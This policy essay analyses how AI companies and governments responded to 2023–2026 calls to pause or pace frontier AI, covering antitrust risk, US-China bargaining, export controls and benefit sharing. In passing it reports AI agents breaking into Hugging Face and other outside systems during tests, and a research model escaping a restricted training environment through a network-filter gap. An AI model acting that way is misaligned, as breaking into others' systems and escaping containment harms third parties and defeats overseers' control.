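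Carbon permits and fishing quotas are more like a cap on compute than a training freeze. They limit how much companies can produce, which tends to raise prices. A training freeze does not limit how much AI a company sells, so it creates no such scarcity. If governments capped compute and shared it out by past use, however, the largest AI companies would receive a valuable asset for free, and a start-up might have to buy its share from them. A company with huge data centres might therefore prefer a compute quota to a freeze on capability, because imitators that matched its model would have to buy part of its quota to run it at the same scale.

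## How AI companies answered the calls to slow down

Market position only partly explains how AI companies have responded to calls for a slowdown since 2023. If companies judged a freeze only by its effect on that position, leaders would usually support one and laggards would resist. The clearest exception is Elon Musk, who has twice backed a slowdown while behind in the race.

### The 2023 letter

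On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter (Rinehart, 2024, *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*). Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had no AI company that could use a pause to catch up with OpenAI, also signed.

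GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so the threshold would have stopped OpenAI from training a better one while everyone else trained models up to GPT-4's level. Such a freeze costs the leader much of its price premium. OpenAI's rivals therefore had a commercial reason to support this pause, whatever they thought about the danger.

Critics accused Musk in particular of wanting a pause so that he could catch up. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023, about two weeks before the letter appeared, he registered a competitor, xAI, which he announced in July. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't settle his motive, because he had been warning about AI since 2014 and had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. A six-month pause would also have ended in September, two months before xAI released its first model, so it might have narrowed OpenAI's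 lead over xAI but would not have closed it.

No company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each company's lack of confidence that the others would follow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign the letter calling for a pause. He said it lacked technical detail about what to pause, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet anyway. Time reported that two months later Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not ask for a pause, so signing it did not set their companies back in the race.

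### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, on July 28, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, said they wanted the option of slowing later and didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

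A GitHub user saved a copy of the list that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It named 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays a rough count of the share of each company's staff who had signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which now owns xAI, conspicuously missing. Support was strongest at a company that was ahead, but this is weak evidence about motives. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has recruited people who share that concern, so its staff would probably have signed at a high rate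 even if the company had been behind.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories also disagreed with each other. Among OpenAI's staff, Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another signatory opposed stopping at all.

### Who agreed in September

Amodei's essay of 12 September asked for more than tools, but the company heads who agreed with it promised much less than it asked for. Altman committed OpenAI only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details still needed work.

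Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the calls to slow down. In a post quoted by ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every company already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace, and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking others to do the same. He also thought companies should use most of their compute to serve people rather than to race towards AI that improves itself.

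Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, defended regulation and described the industry's new concern as responsible. But according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), neither Microsoft nor Meta publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developers should make AI safe by working in the open.

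| Company | Position in the race | Stated view | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At or near the front | Companies should pace development together | Keeping its lead, but also paying for huge computing contracts |
| OpenAI | At or near the front | Supports pacing, and won't wait for a law before acting on safety | Keeping its lead while it loses money |
| Google | One of the leaders | Right direction, details unsettled | Protecting older businesses that can fund its AI for years |
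| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Usually behind those three, but with the largest data centre | "Dario is right" | Catching up |
| Meta | Behind | Each company should set its own pace | Catching up, and putting AI into its apps |
| Microsoft | Relies heavily on other companies' best models | Favours rules and human control, but hasn't joined the pacing plan | Selling whichever model suits the customer |
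| Nvidia | Supplies the chips | Sceptical of Amodei's warnings in 2025 | Selling more chips |

The positions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta fit the claim that leaders favour a freeze and laggards oppose it, and Google's fits loosely. Nvidia is neither a leader nor a laggard, but its scepticism is unsurprising because it would lose orders if training stopped.

SpaceXAI doesn't fit this pattern, because it is a laggard that agreed with Amodei. Musk may believe what he has been saying since 2014. A laggard that thinks it will probably lose the race can also gain from stopping it, as the worked example showed. Or the post may mean little, because agreeing with Amodei didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything.

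Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July statement. This also weakens the claim, but less than it first appears to, because Zhao's position is compatible with Zuckerberg's. Zhao asked for tools that could slow development later, while Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Still, Zhao and the other 61 Meta employees who signed were asking for tools that could one day keep their own employer behind its rivals.

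Whether a company had an accident doesn't explain the split either. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that by late September, models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all broken into outside systems during tests. Meta's accident did not persuade Zuckerberg to coordinate. Meta's market position is therefore a somewhat better explanation, but with only seven companies and several exceptions, the pattern is suggestive at most.

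### What the companies actually paused

Companies' responses to the calls to slow down are better judged by what they give up than by what they endorse. Most of the pauses in 2026 affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the better attempts. The dates below come mainly from the companies' own accounts in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

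| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Until it had added new tests and monitoring |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
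| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |

OpenAI paused training again in late September because its summer security improvements had proved insufficient, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On September 20, an internal research model had found a gap in the network filters and escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

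The pauses were narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic said it stopped only the riskier training tasks and that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and its work on products. OpenAI's two-week pause equals only about 7% of a seven-month lead over China.

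Some of the costs will last longer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model runs it covers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April and temporarily stopped building most new features.

No company paused in 2023, so the later pauses weaken the argument that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused mostly to fix their own failures, which they had reason to do even if no rival followed. OpenAI's safety policy also required a pause once a model reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and in August OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, not just ad hoc decisions.

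The government imposed other delays. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays are evidence of the government's willingness to slow AI, but not of the companies'.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who seek to represent paying subscribers across the country, accuse the companies of unlawfully agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would leave customers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September and its beginnings to the July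 statement.

The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Constantin points out that Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing closely resemble the plaintiffs' case, and that the plaintiffs sued neither Meta nor Microsoft.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category.

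The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. This looks difficult on the reported facts, because neither Altman nor Musk promised in his post to slow down by any particular amount. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have also needed more than evidence that companies behaved alike.

A pact that worked would be easier to attack. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities, stop work on any model that fails, and resume once it meets safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, and Felstead considers how risky each would be under antitrust law:

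| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause together | High, because they promise each other to limit supply |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
| A law requires the pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

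Felstead's main worry is that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving, also help to prove an agreement under antitrust law. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering could endanger the public, calling this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might see catastrophic AI risk differently, since most of the people it threatens are not parties to any sale, but a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

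Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would consider the benefits of a pause, though the cleanest solution would be a law that requires developers to stop at set thresholds. Congress similarly passed a law that banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

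### Why a pact among leaders looks like a cartel

Subscribers have good reason to see a joint slowdown as similar to a cartel, a group of companies that agree to compete less, usually so that they can charge more. If the leading companies slow down together, each can spend less on new models without worrying that another will take its customers.

A voluntary pact would less clearly hurt competitors outside it. Cartels often fail because outsiders expand while the members hold back. If only the four companies slowed down, Meta, Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models would catch up. As in the revenue example, this would cut the leaders' revenue, so a pact that leaves laggards free to continue is a poor way to protect a lead.

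If the leaders persuade a government to turn their preferred terms into law, that would probably harm laggards more than a private pact would. Such a law could keep every company in its current rank, or require safety work that only the largest can afford. Yet the private pact carries the greater legal risk, because American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for a law that would harm their competitors.

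Supporters can answer that a safety pact need not cover prices or customers, and that it would also protect people who never buy AI. How convincing this is depends largely on the pact's terms. A company should be able to resume as soon as it meets a safety standard, even if that lets it overtake the others. An independent body should run the tests, and new companies should be able to join on the same conditions. Felstead also wants conditions that prevent companies from using a safety mechanism to hide ordinary collusion.

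### Investors and share offerings

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, at valuations that Nolan reported could reach a trillion dollars. Their investors are paying mainly for future growth. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a one-year delay in all of a company's profits cuts their present value by about 9%. But the same delay could raise a leading company's value if it also protected the company from rivals, so the share offerings alone don't show whether slowing down would be in a company's interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors will not let the companies slow down, because they have paid for speed.

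OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The delay looks like a bigger sacrifice than a social media post, and so a stronger sign of concern. But a company under investigation for rogue agents might have expected a poor price for its shares, so OpenAI may not have given up much by waiting.

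### Motives and evidence

Critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to make their products sound powerful, and of using it to restrain competition. Either accusation could be true of a particular executive and the danger could still be real. Some evidence for it doesn't depend on trusting Amodei or Altman. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised its own tests were responsible. A UN scientific panel called the incident an early warning of one way people might lose control of AI.

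AI companies' interests are a better reason to examine the terms they propose than to doubt their sincerity. An executive can be sincere about the danger and still prefer a baseline, threshold or set of exemptions that keeps their company ahead. For example, the 2023 open letter proposed pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the case for a pause did not depend on setting the limit there.

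Meta gains if its rivals slow down and it doesn't, but that doesn't make Zuckerberg wrong to say that liability encourages care. The weakness in his argument is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to avoid the worst disasters.

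## How governments answered the calls to slow down

Neither the Chinese nor the American government accepted the company heads' call to slow down. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. China's refusal is unsurprising because it is behind, but the American refusal is harder to explain, since a freeze would have kept the United States ahead.

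### China's objections

Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, told reporters that countries should develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only make AI harder to govern, he said, in remarks that Qi quoted. Leicht and Singer trace the reply partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. They think Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

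Scholars quoted by Qi were blunter. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Ma Jihua predicted that no company would actually slow down. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, blamed American zero-sum thinking, but added that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies had to coordinate.

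Quotations in a state-run paper are better evidence of what Beijing is happy to see in print than of what Chinese experts think in general. Ma's prediction also did not account for the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made that summer. But the charge that a slowdown would protect American dominance has a solid basis in Amodei's own essay, in which he also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

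The United States tightened the chip controls again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026).

China's proposals are about spreading AI, not slowing it. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi offered to set up an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for members and to help developing countries build their skills, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. Later that month, China's vice president promised to train 10,000 engineers from developing countries over five years, according to *Foreign Ministry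 Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 28, 2026*.

This approach suits a country that is behind at the frontier but strong in open-weight models. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that developers downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

Some Chinese scientists favour restraint. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who chairs a government committee on AI governance, joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose limits on dangerous AI. Under one of these limits, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That is closer to a ban on one kind of AI than to a freeze, and it would not lock in the current ranking of countries.

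Xi has come closest to officially endorsing restraint. At the Shenzhen meeting, he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In that account, he did not mention the pace of AI development.

### Why the country ahead refused too

Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to hold them accountable for what they built but agreed that staying ahead of China was important. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, and compared worries about AI safety to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi that week, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI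 "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He again opposed global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In the worked example, a freeze that gives the leader 80% of the benefits is worth 72 points to it. If the leader accepts that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, even certain victory is worth only 65 points (0.7 × 100 − 5), so it should take the freeze. If it thinks racing adds no risk, certain victory is worth 85 points, and it refuses the freeze if it puts its chance of winning above about 86%. This suggests that a leader has to be both sceptical of the danger and very confident of winning to refuse. Trump has expressed such scepticism, and Bessent sounded confident in November, when he said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips.

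A leader that takes the danger seriously might still refuse a freeze that would give up most of AI's potential benefits. The example assumes the benefits under a freeze are worth as much as the prize for winning. If they were worth half as much, the leader would get 36 points from its 80% share, one fewer than from racing. This could matter to an American government that expects AI to transform the economy and the armed forces.

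The United States can also slow China through export controls without slowing down itself, so a government that trusts these controls has less reason to offer a joint freeze. The simple prediction that leaders favour freezes does not account for this option.

Johnson's warning is a stronger objection to slowing down alone than to a joint freeze. Gan finds that domestic pacing rules can raise the risk for the whole world, because they may slow the leader late in the process, when AI is very capable and the laggard can catch up. That is no reason to reject a freeze that China joins and inspectors can verify.

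Commercial interests probably influenced the American position too, even if technology companies believed their own warnings about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they used those warnings to win military contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

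Public opinion doesn't explain the refusal. In an AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. People who dislike the pace of AI may still not want their own country to stop first, so the poll is weaker evidence of support for a freeze than of dissatisfaction with the pace.

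### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written before the Washington meeting, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw room for cooperation on AI's worst dangers. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement.

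The White House announced a channel with China for discussing AI safety and said that Trump and Xi preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Prescott doubts that the channel is significant. It may be only an understanding that Bessent and a Chinese vice premier will answer each other's calls in a crisis. WIRED had reported that China was noncommittal.

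The Shenzhen meeting produced somewhat more. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi also wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. Xinhua's account mentions neither the military agreement nor the guardrails.

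These agreements were relatively easy to reach because they don't affect the gap between the two countries. Each can put a human in charge of its weapons, or answer a telephone, without giving up any compute or delaying a model. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The disputes over AI chips and export controls, which do affect that lead, remained open after Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

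### Trade pressure as a route to a deal

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in October 2026 that China would not accept a pacing deal that made it permanently second. They concluded that the United States had to be prepared to threaten to restrict trade if it wanted a mutual deal. Their earlier proposals relied less on pressure. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they recommended that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab.

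To throttle trade is to restrict its flow. Whereas a side payment makes a deal better for the laggard, a trade threat makes refusing it worse. In the worked example, the 80% freeze gives the laggard 18 points, 5 fewer than racing. Suppose the leader threatens a trade fight that would cost each side 10 points:

| Situation | Leader's payoff without a deal | Laggard's payoff without a deal | Value of the freeze to the laggard | Does the laggard accept? |
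|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 37 | 23 | 18 | No |
| A trade fight would cost each side 10 | 27 | 13 | 18 | Yes |
| The laggard finds other suppliers and would lose only 3 | 27 | 20 | 18 | No |
| A trade fight would cost each side 10, but the laggard sees a 40% chance that the leader will cheat it of its share | 27 | 13 | 10.8 | No |

The threat works only if the laggard believes it. If the laggard refuses, carrying out the threat reduces the leader's payoff from 37 to 27, so the laggard may expect the leader to back down. Chip controls are a more believable threat because they can help the leader win. If they raised the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 70%, racing would be worth 44 points to the leader and 16 to the laggard. The laggard should then prefer the freeze, which is worth 18 to it.

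But the main difficulty with using chip controls as leverage is that the same advantage makes it harder to believe the leader will lift them after a deal. If the laggard expects the controls to stay, it may also expect fewer than 18 points from the freeze.

China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that China's export controls on these metals frightened the Trump administration into a truce over technology. This is some of the best available evidence that trade pressure can change a rival's AI policy, but China was the one applying the pressure, and it won only looser American rules on technology, a much smaller concession than a freeze.

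American leverage over chips is weaker than the gap in compute suggests. According to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, and that December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. By selling permission to export, the United States gave up part of what it could offer in a deal over AI. China has also not bought many of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that it had not taken up Trump's offer, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026), and in November Bessent described a shortage of H200 orders.

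Chinese companies may still lack compute despite weak demand for H200s. They can also rent chips abroad or obtain them in breach of the controls. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, find that American chips have helped Chinese developers catch up, because key technology still leaks to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that the controls have raised costs in China but that its companies have adapted with more efficient models and software. If they keep adapting, the threat will weaken.

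Critics of the controls think the controls make an agreement less likely. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Chinese leaders could be more cautious about AI if the United States convinced them that it did not want to destabilise their government. An American columnist encountered this suspicion in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that he cited American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons as a model, and his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

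The history of the controls supports this suspicion. The United States imposed the main ones in October 2022, five months before the open letter that called for a pause, so it can't have designed them as leverage for one. American officials still defend them mainly as a way to stay ahead. They have not publicly offered to lift them in return for a freeze, so the controls give China no reason to agree to one.

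The controls have not prevented all cooperation, though. Three days after the new rules of 16 November, Xi met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. This required little sacrifice from China, so it doesn't show that China would accept a freeze under pressure.

Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China won't accept permanent second place just because Americans ask it to, but pressure probably also increases mistrust, as their critics say. In the example, the threat of a trade fight works only if the laggard thinks the leader is more than about 72% likely to keep its word. The United States would therefore have to make its promise to lift the restrictions as believable as its threat to impose them.

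Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) contrasts bargaining over the controls with enforcing them strictly, and describes a middle path as more likely than either. That path could be the worst of the three for a freeze, because loose controls would put little pressure on China but still look like containment.

### Countries outside the top two

García Herrero (2026) concludes in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither the United States nor China intends to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, has no part in the conversation. Yet other countries would share the damage from an AI catastrophe. Most have little chance of winning the race, so they would give up less than China by supporting a freeze. They would still lose the use of better models, and perhaps the chance to become less dependent on the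 two leaders.

Canadians saw the effects of this dependence in June 2026. According to Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday but took it offline by Friday because the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to it. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, said the brief restrictions were meant to protect infrastructure (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). Other governments could still conclude that a freeze would leave them reliant on models that Washington can switch off.

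The United States may also force other countries to choose a side. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 partner countries that they cannot also join China's AI framework. A joint freeze might reduce this pressure, or it might leave the two leaders competing only for customers and allies.

The form of a freeze would matter a lot to the European Union. Its AI Act already makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't limit how fast the models improve. The EU is paying for large computing centres because it has fallen behind. A cap on compute based on today's data centres would disadvantage the EU, which hasn't built its new centres yet, much as the 1921 baseline disadvantaged France, which had neglected its navy. A limit on capability that let laggards match the best existing models would suit European companies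 such as Mistral much better.

India has emphasised access to AI over restraint. It made development and wider access the main themes of the international AI summit it hosted in February 2026. It also hosted the BRICS summit where Xi made his offers. Its objections to nuclear treaties that favoured the countries ahead suggest it would scrutinise any baseline. It has some bargaining power because both leaders want its cooperation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the United States give India, Israel and Poland better access to advanced chips than the Biden administration had planned.

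The Gulf states have invested heavily in the expectation that the AI race will continue. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati company, would build the first part, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. A freeze on training alone might do the Emirates little harm, since the campus could still run existing models for customers, but a compute cap could leave much of it unbuilt. The Emirates need American licences for the chips, so they would find it hard to resist a cap that Washington supported.

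A freeze between the United States and China would eventually need these other countries to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Countries with money, electricity and access to chips could therefore ask for something in return for joining, although their bargaining power would start small and grow only as they approached the frozen frontier.

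## What a leader can offer those behind

A country that gives up frontier development will want something in return, and cash is only one possibility. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups the options into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money AI earns. The paper is mainly about poorer countries, and a rival such as China would judge the same offers differently. Ethiopia would gain from cheap access to a good model whatever the United States did with its other models, but China would consider whether the access made up for staying second.

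In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it towards the receiver. Justen suspects that benefits alone would not persuade China to stop building very advanced AI, because the United States could later break the deal and leave China with little. Side payments are hard to design because the laggard will discount anything the leader can easily take back, and irreversible transfers would often help the laggard build frontier AI of its own.

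| Offer | What the receiver could do with it | Can the leader take it back? | Does it narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or a share of profits | Anything, including buying chips | No, but it can stop paying | Only if the receiver spends it on AI |
| Use of models through a controlled service | Use them throughout its economy, and train its own models on the answers | Yes, within hours | In use, yes; in the ability to build models, only through copying |
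| Compute | Run models, or train them if nobody checks | Cloud access, yes; delivered chips, no | Yes |
| Safety research | Make its own models safer, and sometimes more useful | No | Slightly |
| Technology for building models | Build similar models and improve on them | No | Yes, probably more than anything else |
| A vote in a joint project | Influence decisions, or block them | Only by leaving the project or ignoring its rules | In control over AI, yes |
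| Concessions on unrelated matters | Depends on the concession | Tariff cuts, quickly; territory or bases, slowly | No |

### Money

Dennis and colleagues point out that receivers may value cash more than goods or services worth the same amount, because they can choose how to spend it. That freedom is also a drawback for the leader, because a laggard could use the money to stockpile chips for when the freeze ends.

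The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out in 2020. Before making large profits, an AI company would promise to give away part of them if they ever reached an extraordinary share of the world's output. In an illustrative schedule, the company gives away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%.

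If world output is $120 trillion, a company with profits of $500 billion would give away $3.8 billion, and one with profits of $6 trillion would give away about $971 billion. The clause costs a company little until its profits are larger than any company's in history, so a company might sign. But it is poor compensation for a freeze, because a freeze makes the profits that would be shared much less likely.

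The nearest real example is OpenAI, which capped its investors' returns in 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and OpenAI promised anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. Dennis and colleagues add that company directors may have a legal duty to shareholders that conflicts with giving profits away.

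Governments could avoid that problem by taxing AI companies, or by buying shares in them and sending the dividends abroad. The shares would still earn some money from sales of existing models during a freeze.

### Use of the leader's models

If a leader sells access to a model but keeps the weights, it can watch what other countries do with the model and cut them off. Justen describes how the leader could limit access further by offering a model one to three generations old or one built for a single field such as healthcare, or by slowing the model down and filtering its answers.

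Access to American models would be a real concession to China, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their services there as of January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China threatens war unless the United States slows down. The United States accepts monitoring, and China might also get the previous generation of American models or a share of American growth. But Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, so the previous generation might be little better than what China already has. To interest China, the United States would probably have to offer its current models, which would make distillation easier.

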